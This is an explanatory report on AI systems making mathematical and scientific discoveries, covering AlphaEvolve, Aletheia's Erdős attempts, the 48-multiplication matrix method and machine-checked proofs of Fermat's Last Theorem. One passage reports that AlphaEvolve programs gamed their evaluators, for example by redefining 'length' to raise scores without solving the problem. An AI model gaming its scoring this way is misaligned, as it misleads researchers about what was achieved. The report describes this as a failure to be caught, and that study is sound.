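# Using AI to speed up scientific and technological discovery: the evidence from mathematics, cybersecurity and persuasion

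## What counts as a discovery, and how weak and strong ones differ

Scientists have used computers to search for new knowledge for about half a century. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) traces the practice to programs of the 1970s and 1980s such as BACON, which searched for simple numerical laws linking two variables. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory robot named Adam became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own in 2009. Most of the systems behind more recent results are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They can attempt a mathematical proof, search software for flaws an attacker could use, or write messages meant to change a reader's mind.

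Many people expect AI systems to speed up science and technology as a whole. Whether the results so far support this depends on what kind they are. Answering a backlog of small questions can speed up research only as far as those questions were holding it up, whereas a new method can change what other researchers can do.

In this report, a discovery is an addition to public knowledge that someone has checked. A weak discovery is a correct result that comes from applying known methods to a question somebody had already posed, and that a competent specialist could have found given time. A strong discovery is a result that specialists had seriously tried and failed to get, or one that introduces a method or concept that others build on.

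Suppose a mathematician ended a 1975 paper with a conjecture about colouring networks, and nobody returned to it. An AI system that now settles it with a two-page argument of a kind graduate students learn has made a weak discovery. The discovery would be strong if the system used a new way of counting colourings that other people then applied to their own problems, even though the conjecture would be no more famous.

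These are working definitions, with parts taken from two groups of authors who wrote about mathematics. This report extends them to security and persuasion, which neither group proposed.

### Two proposals from mathematics

The working definition of a strong discovery draws on *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026), which describes a final test of mathematical discovery. To pass, a person or machine must either solve an open problem, such as a famous conjecture, or find a concept that helps to solve one or that opens new directions and so is used often afterwards. The working definition is stricter in that an open problem counts towards strength only if specialists had already tried to solve it.

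The same essay lists ten criteria for an AI agent that discovers mathematics by itself. In shortened form, they are:

1. The agent works in an open-ended mathematical language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts.
2. It produces proofs that others can verify.
3. It can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning hard to prove from what it already knows.
4. It proposes new theorems and proves them.
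5. It proposes new definitions.
6. It selects a few of its proposals as especially interesting, and these are its discoveries.
7. It gives reasons for the selection.
8. It can produce a research programme as well as a proof.
9. Independent criteria, human evaluation among them, support its selection.
10. When it adds its discoveries to its knowledge and starts again, it keeps finding new ones.

Most of the list concerns judgement about what to ask and what to keep. A system that only answers questions people give it could fail half of the criteria and still prove a famous conjecture, which would be a strong discovery. The ten criteria therefore set a standard for autonomy that is higher than discovery requires.

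For the reasons in criterion 7, Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a measure of usefulness that earlier researchers developed for libraries of computer code. Let P be an existing body of definitions and A a new abstraction, for instance a concept that covers a pattern which keeps recurring in P. The utility of A is then

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten using A)

where cost is a measure of complexity, roughly how much one has to write down. With invented figures, if the old body costs 1,000 units, the new concept costs 20, and the rewritten body costs 700, the concept has a utility of 280. A concept that shortens nothing scores −20. The formula gives an exact sense to the idea that a concept earns its place through use, although it measures use in a body of work that already exists. Whether other mathematicians will take the concept up is something only time can tell, and the essay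 proposes following citations to find out.

The criteria do not yet provide a reliable measure. Barkeshli and colleagues had three language models grade five existing discovery systems against them. On whether AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeated variation, proposes new definitions, one model answered no, one yes and one partly. According to the essay, as of April 2026 there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow domains where a computer searches a space people have defined in advance, though this assessment may soon be out of date.

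The definition of a weak discovery draws more on Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. They work at or with Google DeepMind, where they built Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises mathematical proofs in ordinary language. They propose grading every AI-assisted result on two separate scales. The first is for who supplied the core mathematical content: H for primarily human work, C for a collaboration in which humans and AI were both essential, and A for essentially autonomous work by the AI. The second is for mathematical significance, regardless of who or what produced the result. Google DeepMind (2026) presented the scheme as a suggestion, following long discussions with mathematicians.

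| Significance | Criterion | Where the team placed its own results |
|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 (A) |
| 1, minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a research paper | Erdős problem 1051 (A) |
| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a sound peer-reviewed journal | One paper at A, two at C, two at H |
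| 3, major advance | Fit for the five leading general mathematics journals | None |
| 4, landmark | Of importance to a generation, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

The Erdős problems are more than a thousand questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, and a public website lists them with their status. Results at levels 0 and 1 are weak discoveries if they are new, and results at levels 3 and 4 would be strong ones. Level 2 is harder to classify because Feng and colleagues deliberately made it wide enough to include nearly everything professional mathematicians publish, from very minor papers to extremely influential ones. They warn the public against taking a grade of A2 to mean that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. Level 2 includes both weak and strong discoveries, so the grade alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

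### Five questions to ask of any claim

The strength of a discovery depends on whether the result is correct, whether it is new, whether specialists had tried and failed to get it, whether others build on it, and who did which part of the work. A result can be strong on some of these criteria and weak on others.

To be correct, an answer must address the question that was meant. When Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the Erdős problems, human graders judged 63 of its answers technically correct, but 50 of those addressed a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one, and so added nothing to mathematics.

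Novelty is harder to establish, since it is a claim that no earlier solution exists anywhere. Erdős posed problem 397 in 1980, and the website still marked it as open when Aletheia solved it. The problem is nearly identical to a question in a 2012 test for selecting the Chinese olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors apparently did not notice. Feng and colleagues count problem 935 as an autonomous solution in one place and as a rediscovery in another. They call their classification an upper bound on novelty, and add that a model may reproduce something it absorbed in training without anyone being able to trace the source.

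Many developers of automated research systems do not report checking whether their results are new. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems, mostly in computing, and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them but reported a method for checking novelty for only 38%. The 38% is approximate, because the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about code.

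The length of time a problem has been open is poor evidence that specialists tried and failed to solve it. Feng and colleagues concluded that many Erdős problems had remained open because they were obscure and the right experts had never spent time on them. Published partial results, or specialists' accounts of where they got stuck, would be better evidence.

The team's one A2 paper is a borderline case. Three mathematicians had worked out some examples of eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, but did not know how to determine them all. Aletheia found a general method using tools from algebraic combinatorics, a field the three did not know. Specialists had fallen short, which suggests a strong discovery, but the tools already existed, and a combinatorialist who happened to look at the question might have answered it. On present evidence, it seems fairer to call the discovery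 weak but near the boundary, though that would change if other mathematicians took up the method.

It takes years to find out whether others build on a result. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) compares existing mathematics to a mine in which an AI miner digs towards results, and allows that AI may be unable to do some work, such as coming up with unexpected definitions or new viewpoints. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) follows the mathematician William Thurston in holding that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding, for which formal arguments are not enough. On that view, a correct proof of a famous theorem is a small contribution if nobody learns anything from it. The working definition is more lenient and would count such a proof as strong.

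A result graded A, for "autonomous", may still have depended on people, because the grade covers only finding the answer, not choosing the problem or checking the answer. For the eigenweights paper, people posed the questions and wrote the final text. Feng and colleagues propose that authors publish a short "interaction card" listing who did what in order. The eigenweights card has three exchanges. In the first, a human asks about one type of mathematical group and Aletheia returns a complete solution, and the other two repeat this for two more types. The card for another paper, on arrangements of particles that repel each other, shows a less expected pattern, in which Aletheia supplied the outline and key ideas and the human authors worked out the proofs.

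Other scales define autonomy differently. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the highest level is an AI "research associate" that plans and runs experiments from a researcher's idea, while the researcher still verifies correctness, confirms originality and decides what deserves publication. "Highest autonomy" in one paper may therefore not mean the same thing as "essentially autonomous" in another. Jedlička thinks the distinction between a tool, a collaborator and a discoverer is becoming hard to maintain.

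### How the three fields check a claim, and what a check costs

Mathematicians check a proof by reading it. According to Feng and colleagues, peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year, papers often run past 100 pages, and only a handful of people may be able to judge a solution to a given problem. Their own trial shows how AI can shift the work from finding solutions to checking them. Aletheia worked through 700 open Erdős problems in about a week in December 2025 and returned 212 possible solutions. A team of mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant areas, took until 21 December to do a first sift, and specialists then had to go through what remained.

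The alternative is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. This removes nearly all doubt about the logic. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement captures the intended meaning of the original question, and the check doesn't show whether the result is new or interesting.

In security, a claim concerns a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Another researcher reproduces the flaw by running the program on the input that triggers it, and the maintainer (the person or team responsible for the program) confirms that it is real. This is quick when the report includes a working example and slow when it gives only a plausible description, because the maintainer then has to study the code to find out whether anything is wrong. Maintainers are often volunteers, and a false report takes them as much reading as a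 true one.

Confirming a flaw shows that it is real and usually that it is new, but the flaw may still be minor. If an AI system found one more place where an image viewer writes past the end of its reserved memory, the discovery would be weak however many people used the viewer, because programmers have known about this type of error for decades. If the system instead showed how to recover passwords from the time a device takes to wake from sleep, it would reveal that programs without any familiar error are open to attack. That would be a new class of attack, and a strong discovery if other researchers went on to find further instances.

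Security databases record how severe a vulnerability is and whether attackers have used it. Both are related to the strength of a discovery, but neither measures it directly. According to *Q* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports of vulnerabilities accelerated sharply in 2026, reports of high-severity ones generally accelerated less, and lists of flaws that attackers have used grew much more slowly than lists of all known flaws.

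Persuasion has no equivalent of a proof or a crashing program, so researchers rely on randomised experiments. They randomly assign people to read one message or another, or to talk with an AI system or a human, and compare the groups' opinions afterwards. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond random variation can be attributed to what they read or heard. Participants are the main expense. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment with two groups needs about 16/d² people in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of size d, where d is the difference between the groups' average opinions divided by the standard deviation within the groups. An effect of 0.1 requires about 1,600 people per group, and one of 0.05 about 6,400. Some positive results will still be flukes, so a general claim needs other teams to repeat the experiment with different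 topics and people.

An AI system that does well in such an experiment has shown a skill. The experimenters have discovered how persuasive the system is, but neither they nor the system have necessarily learned why people change their minds. Suppose a system rewrites an appeal for organ donors and the new version brings in more sign-ups. If nobody had used that wording before and the experiment was sound, this is at most a weak discovery about one message. A strong discovery might be that people change their opinions more when a message begins with the reason they themselves gave for holding them, provided this was not already known and holds across subjects and countries. Somebody would also have to state the principle, since a system might exploit it in every conversation without anyone, including its developers, being able to say what it was.

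Ding and colleagues argue that a discovery by an AI system is trustworthy when an external check, rather than the system's own assessment, decides what counts. They rank formal proof above tests that a computer can run, and both above human judgement. By that ranking, mathematics and security have an advantage over persuasion in checking correctness, but all three fields still depend on people to judge novelty and importance.

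### Can a system without understanding discover anything?

Some philosophers would say that an AI system cannot be a discoverer because it does not understand what it produces. Duede and Friedman call this view Cognitivist and argue against it in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*.

The Cognitivist account draws its appeal from cases like the terracotta army near Xi'an. The farmers who struck the first fragments while digging a well in 1974 found something of great importance, but few people would say they made a scientific discovery. The palaeontologists who spent years searching the Canadian Arctic and in 2004 found Tiktaalik, a fossil form between fish and four-legged animals, clearly did make one. On the Cognitivist account, they had three things the farmers lacked: competence in the field, an awareness of the limits of that competence, and general knowledge of the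 subject. The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini defends the first two requirements and concludes that AI systems do not meet them. She argues that their output reflects patterns in training data, and that when a language model gives reasons, nobody can tell whether those are its actual reasons.

Duede and Friedman reply by citing the discovery of pulsars. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed a recurring irregularity in the chart from a new radio telescope. She could not explain it or say which theory it contradicted, and the astronomer Antony Hewish and others later worked out what it was. If discovery required being able to explain a finding, she would not have discovered the pulsar, which Duede and Friedman consider absurd. They propose that to discover is to succeed in revealing a gap in knowledge or in bridging one that others had identified.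 By this definition Bell Burnell made a discovery because she revealed a gap, and so did the palaeontologists, who bridged one. The farmers did not, because they exposed an object by accident.

Duede and Friedman's main AI example is a rule for bin packing, the task of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible. Here the items arrive one at a time. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item where it will leave the least space. Researchers had a language model write new rules as short programs, and an evaluator, a program that scores answers automatically, tested each one over roughly a million rounds. The winning rule lowers the score of the container that best fit would choose by the fourth power of the space that would remain, which tends to avoid small, unusable gaps. It did better than the standard rules, and Duede and Friedman credit the system with the discovery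 because the researchers could not have found the rule alone. They don't give a calculator such credit, because it only speeds up the search for answers that people could in principle already obtain.

The pulsar case only partly supports their argument. Bell Burnell knew her instrument well enough to see that one trace was unlike the rest, and she knew to keep recording. A discoverer can evidently lack deep knowledge of the field, but the case doesn't show that a discoverer can lack understanding altogether. The remark about calculators, applied strictly, would also mean crediting AI systems only with strong discoveries, because weak ones are by definition results that a competent specialist could have found given time.

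The dispute matters less than it may seem for predicting the pace of science. If a proof is correct and new, mathematics has gained a theorem, whoever deserves the credit. A social version of the objection, that only someone with standing in the scientific community can present a finding as a discovery, also matters less for these predictions. Duede and Friedman concede that present AI systems mostly lack such standing, but answer that standing is a convention science could change.

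They do accept that the missing capacities are useful in practice. A scientist who can explain why a finding matters has done some of the work of judging whether it deserves attention before anyone else spends time on it. Aletheia could not do this reliably for the Erdős problems, so the mathematicians who read its answers had to work out which of the correct ones were irrelevant.

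## How AI systems search for mathematical results and check them

AI systems have found new mathematical results in two main ways. In program search, a language model writes computer programs, an evaluator scores them, and the model writes new versions of the best ones. In proof writing, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers) drafts an argument in ordinary mathematical language, looks for errors and revises it. Program search suits questions about the best example of something, such as the densest packing of spheres, because a computer can measure how good each example is. A statement about infinitely many cases usually needs a proof.

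### Searching for programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, was an early program-search system. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* reports that it found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any known before. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each axis, in which no three points lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). FunSearch wrote a short program to build the set instead of listing the points directly, and the evaluator ran the program and checked the result. FunSearch also produced the bin-packing rule that Duede and Friedman discuss.

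Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor. FunSearch worked on a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines, gets by with thousands of suggestions, and does better as the underlying model improves. It works in a loop:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator that takes a candidate answer and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluator.
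2. AlphaEvolve takes one earlier program from its database to improve and several others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit, consisting of a passage of code to remove and a passage to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the new program, often on easy tests first so that faulty programs drop out before they use much computing time.
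5. The evaluator scores the program, which then joins the database. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that pays off later.
6. The loop starts again from step 2.

The language model does not learn anything from this loop. All the progress accumulates in the database.

### A worked example: multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the textbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

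Multiplying two complex numbers shows how such a saving is possible. The product (a + bi)(c + di) equals (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, which takes four multiplications to compute directly. The three products ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d) are enough, because subtracting the first two from the third gives ad + bc. This method needs a few extra additions, but it is worthwhile when a, b, c and d are large matrices, because multiplying large matrices takes much longer than adding them.

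Finding a faster method amounts to finding a shorter sum of the form

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

T is a fixed three-dimensional array that records which products of entries contribute to which entry of the answer. Each term on the right stands for one multiplication, where u gives the mixture of entries from the first matrix, v gives the mixture from the second, and w determines where the product goes in the answer. R is the number of multiplications.

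Novikov and colleagues started from a standard program that fills in the u, v and w with random numbers and adjusts them step by step until the sum comes close to T. AlphaEvolve rewrote this program extensively over 15 rounds of editing. For instance, it added random noise to widen the search and a penalty that pulled the numbers towards whole and half numbers. To score each version, the evaluator ran it from many random starting points and recorded the smallest R it reached and the share of starts that reached it. The evaluator also rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number, so that a solution had to satisfy the equation exactly.

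The search found a solution with R = 48 for matrices of complex numbers. According to Novikov and colleagues, designing a method with fewer than 49 multiplications had been an open problem for 56 years. The claim excludes methods that use fewer multiplications but do not work when the entries are themselves matrices. It also excludes arithmetic that contains only 0 and 1, where an earlier DeepMind system had reached 47. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve beat the best known method for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes and equalled it for 38.

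The small saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds when a large matrix is split repeatedly into 4 × 4 blocks. The work needed for an N × N matrix grows roughly as N^2.792 with the new method, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can be split six times, so the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications. Methods with much smaller exponents have existed for decades, but they are faster only for matrices far too large to use in practice.

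Other researchers soon built on the result. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) then reduced the additions and other quick operations to 204, in a version that works in any number system that allows division by two. The original result counts as a strong discovery by the working definition, because specialists had tried and failed to get below 49 multiplications and others have since used the answer. It was only partly autonomous, because people chose the problem, expressed it as a sum and wrote the evaluator.

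### Why program search needs a score

The loop can improve a program only if the evaluator scores a slightly better version higher than a slightly worse one. In the matrix search, R changes only in whole steps, and the share of successful starts measured progress between them.

Designing such a score takes work. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them wanted to cut every edge in a set using as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. Counting the hyperplanes did not show whether a program that used six was close to finding a solution with five. The mathematician and the developers therefore discussed giving partial credit to five hyperplanes that cut most of the edges, with a heavy penalty for each edge missed. The mathematician warned that a 99% solution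 to this problem can look very different from a complete one.

Programs also raised their scores without solving the problem. One defined a new kind of list in which "length" had a different meaning. Bäuerle and colleagues found that this was common, even though a second AI system screened each experiment for known loopholes before it started. Mathematicians often had to stop a run, close the loophole and start again.

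A high score can also come without an explanation. In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that would work for every whole number n but scored it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best possible answer for all perfect squares, but sometimes the program it produced did not show why the answer worked.

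The score may be approximate during the search as long as the final check is exact. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to lower the best proven upper limit on the exponent for multiplying very large matrices. Each candidate program ran for about five hours using ordinary rounded decimals. At the end, the researchers converted the solution to exact fractions and recomputed everything, rounding each logarithm in the direction that could not make the result look better than it was.

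Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot handle tasks that depend on manual experiments, because it needs an automatic evaluator. It also cannot handle much of mathematics, because there is no simple formula for determining whether a proof with one missing step is nearly finished or beyond repair.

### Writing, criticising and revising a proof

Proof-writing agents such as Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that attempted the Erdős problems, replace the evaluator with a model that criticizes its own drafts. The model first drafts a complete argument, then checks it for a step that doesn't follow, a missing case, or a cited theorem that is misstated. If it finds a fault, it repairs the argument or starts again. The cycle continues until the model finds no more faults or the agent gives up.

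Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives examples from an August 2026 project in which many copies of the company's Claude model checked each other's mathematics. One copy had approved a lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one) by cancelling "multiply by r" from both sides of an equation. Another copy objected that this cancellation isn't always valid. On a clock face, for example, 2 × 1 and 2 × 7 both come to 2 o'clock, although 1 and 7 are different, and the objects in the lemma can behave the same way. The first copy rechecked its argument, found that the lemma was false as written, and decided to post a correction.

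Developers often run many attempts in parallel, which makes good criticism more important. Suppose that 2 out of 100 attempts at a hard problem are correct, and that the critic passes every correct proof and 5% of the faulty ones. About five wrong proofs will then pass along with the two correct ones. Aletheia's filter had this weakness, and most of the answers it returned for the Erdős problems were wrong. More rounds of criticism help less if the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the proof and misses the same errors. In the Anthropic project, one reviewer accepted a false lemma based on a general argument, and another caught the error by calculating a specific case.

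*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* traces part of the difficulty to how language models produce text. They write one piece at a time, which keeps neighbouring sentences consistent but doesn't guarantee that a long argument is consistent as a whole, and most keep no machine-checkable record of what they have proved. Even so, the method works well on hard problems of moderate length. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with solutions written in natural language.

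### Training on checkable answers

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and developers have traditionally refined it using human ratings of its answers. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) argues that such models rarely go beyond human expertise, because human judgement is the standard they are trained to meet. He calls them knowledge-sharing models, useful mainly for passing on what somebody already knows.

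Developers have since begun to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each of a large number of problems many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The program rewards any route to the right answer, including one that no person has written down, so the examples in the training text no longer limit how well the model can perform. Cunningham calls the resulting models knowledge-creating, though he regards their difference from earlier models as one of degree.

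Cunningham expects extra computing time to help knowledge-creating models more than knowledge-sharing ones. Once a knowledge-sharing model has told a user what an expert would say, asking again adds little. With a knowledge-creating model, it can be worth using billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on a single problem if the solution is widely useful. Cunningham supports his case with a growing list of announced discoveries, but a controlled comparison of the two kinds of training would be stronger evidence. He also acknowledges that more reasoning may not replace new data in fields without a simple underlying structure.

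One weakness of the technique in mathematics is that it rewards a correct guess as much as a sound argument. If the answer to a question is 12, a model can reach it by spotting a pattern in small cases and guessing. A proof has no final number to check, so training on proofs requires something that can judge the whole argument.

### Formal proof and automatic formalisation

Lean, the most widely used language for formal proofs, dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Users have to break a proof down into very basic steps, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks each step against a few logical rules and axioms. Users can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that the kernel has already checked.

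Formalising a proof used to be slow, because ordinary proofs skip steps that readers will find obvious and rely on a large published literature, most of which nobody had put into Lean. In automatic formalisation, a language model translates the statement and proof into Lean, which either accepts them or returns an error message that the model uses to try again. Lean can only accept or reject what the model writes, but splitting a long proof into thousands of small statements makes up for much of this limitation, because Lean checks each statement separately.

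Some companies have built this check into the search for proofs. At the 2025 Olympiad, the startup Harmonic's system, Aristotle, wrote its solutions in Lean from the start. Early attempts to translate existing mathematics went less well. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks but was full of errors.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

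Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after reviewers had found a serious gap in an earlier version. The proof is 129 pages long, and he wrote part of it with his former student Richard Taylor. A team led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London has been working on a formal proof of the theorem in Lean since 2024, with funding until 2029.

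In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with about 13 million lines of Lean and 29,511 theorems. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, using about six billion tokens. The people involved wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally told the agents what to do first. The agents drew heavily on earlier human work. They followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other.

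The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform that links all of a project's statements in a single tree, according to DAPLab (2026) at Columbia University. An agent could see which statements were still unproved, prove one, and leave it for others to use. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone started on a proof, and they caught several false ones.

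Because Prove2Me checks each statement separately, the team rebuilt the whole proof outside the platform as a single project. The build would have failed if the proof had contained any gap or used more than Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, written independently of Lean's kernel, also accepted the proof.

By 9 November, according to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's researchers said they could do the same work in 30 hours, about a ninth of the original time.

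Fermat's Last Theorem had already been proved in 1995, so this result answers no open question and isn't a mathematical discovery by the working definition. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, the man of the title, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The result matters for the pace of discovery because checking proofs has been slow and expensive, and this proof was very long.

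### The classification of finite simple groups

Within two months the startup Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof is much longer. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries that one can combine and undo, and the theorem lists all the finite simple groups, from which all other finite groups are built. Scientific American puts the original proof at between 10,000 and 15,000 pages, spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant thought it would be hopeless to ask people to formalise something so long, but suggested it as a standard challenge for AI because the individual arguments need little advanced theory.

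Axiom says that its system found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all of them minor and correctable. This is reassuring about the theorem, but it also shows that small mistakes can remain in the literature for years after peer review. The count is Axiom's own, though Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are satisfied with the company's formalisations.

Axiom also formalised the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry. According to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, its roughly 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians can now build formal proofs in that field without first formalising its foundations.

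Formalising a proof is most useful when experts are still unsure whether it is correct. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired proof grew to more than 500 pages. By 10 November 2026 the result also had a formal proof, which gives mathematicians much better grounds for relying on it.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

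The proof checker itself can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that led Lean to accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's proof depended on the bug, but the episode shows the value of also checking proofs with a second checker written by different programmers.

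A more common risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. If someone formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and forgot the word "positive", the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If they added a condition that no numbers can meet, the statement would be true and trivial to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. Anthropic used a tool to compare its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with a reference version, which a person can read in a minute. Statements that depend on long chains of definitions are much harder to inspect, because an error in any definition changes the theorem's meaning.

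Theorem names can also mislead. Anthropic's proof includes theorems named after Mazur, Ribet and others, but only in the special cases the argument needs. The project's documentation warns readers not to cite them as formal versions of the general theorems.

Lean also has no measure of importance. The Fermat proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, and the kernel accepted them all by the same rules as the final result. A program could generate a million new theorems by adding 1 to both sides of equations already in Mathlib, and Lean would accept every one even though mathematicians would have no use for them.

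## Single mathematical results: what was proved, by whom, and how it was checked

Much of the public discussion of AI and discovery concerns a few results in mathematics, and one of the early claims was wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that its GPT-5 model had solved open Erdős problems. According to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions, the literature already contained solutions to them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, documented the error.

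GPT-5 had found the existing solutions, which is useful to anyone working on those problems. By the working definition it made no discovery, because none of the answers were new. When OpenAI announced its next result in May 2026, which held up, eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentioned the criticism the company had received over the earlier episode.

### The unit-distance conjecture

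On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit-distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbours one unit away and each pair involves two points.

A grid does better if the unit is longer than the spacing. Take the distance √65. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², one can cover this distance by moving 1 across and 8 up, or 4 across and 7 up, and so on, for a total of 16 possible moves. Shrinking the whole grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore gives about 8n pairs, ignoring the edges. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, and the best grids reach about

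n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. As n grows, the term C/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

For decades most mathematicians believed him, and nobody improved significantly on the grid. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3), which left a wide gap between this bound and the grid's count. Mathematicians also found some indirect evidence for the conjecture by proving that it holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

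OpenAI's model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n. The original proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that 0.014 works. This is a gain of a factor of n^0.014, which is only about 25 even for 10^100 points, but the extra 0.014 in the exponent does not shrink as n grows, so the conjecture is false. The true rate of growth is still unknown.

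The new construction starts from the reason the grid works. The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, the two kinds of move that cover a distance of √65. More prime factors allow more combinations, but they also make the distance longer, so the grid needs more points.

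The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, which have more symmetries and produce many more differences of length one. To prove that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers (endless chains of number systems, each containing the one before) and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which gives conditions under which such a chain never stops. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they had consequences for points in a plane.

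OpenAI says the model is built for general-purpose reasoning and had no special training for mathematics or for this problem. The company's staff tested it on a collection of Erdős problems they had chosen. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, to which Bloom contributed.

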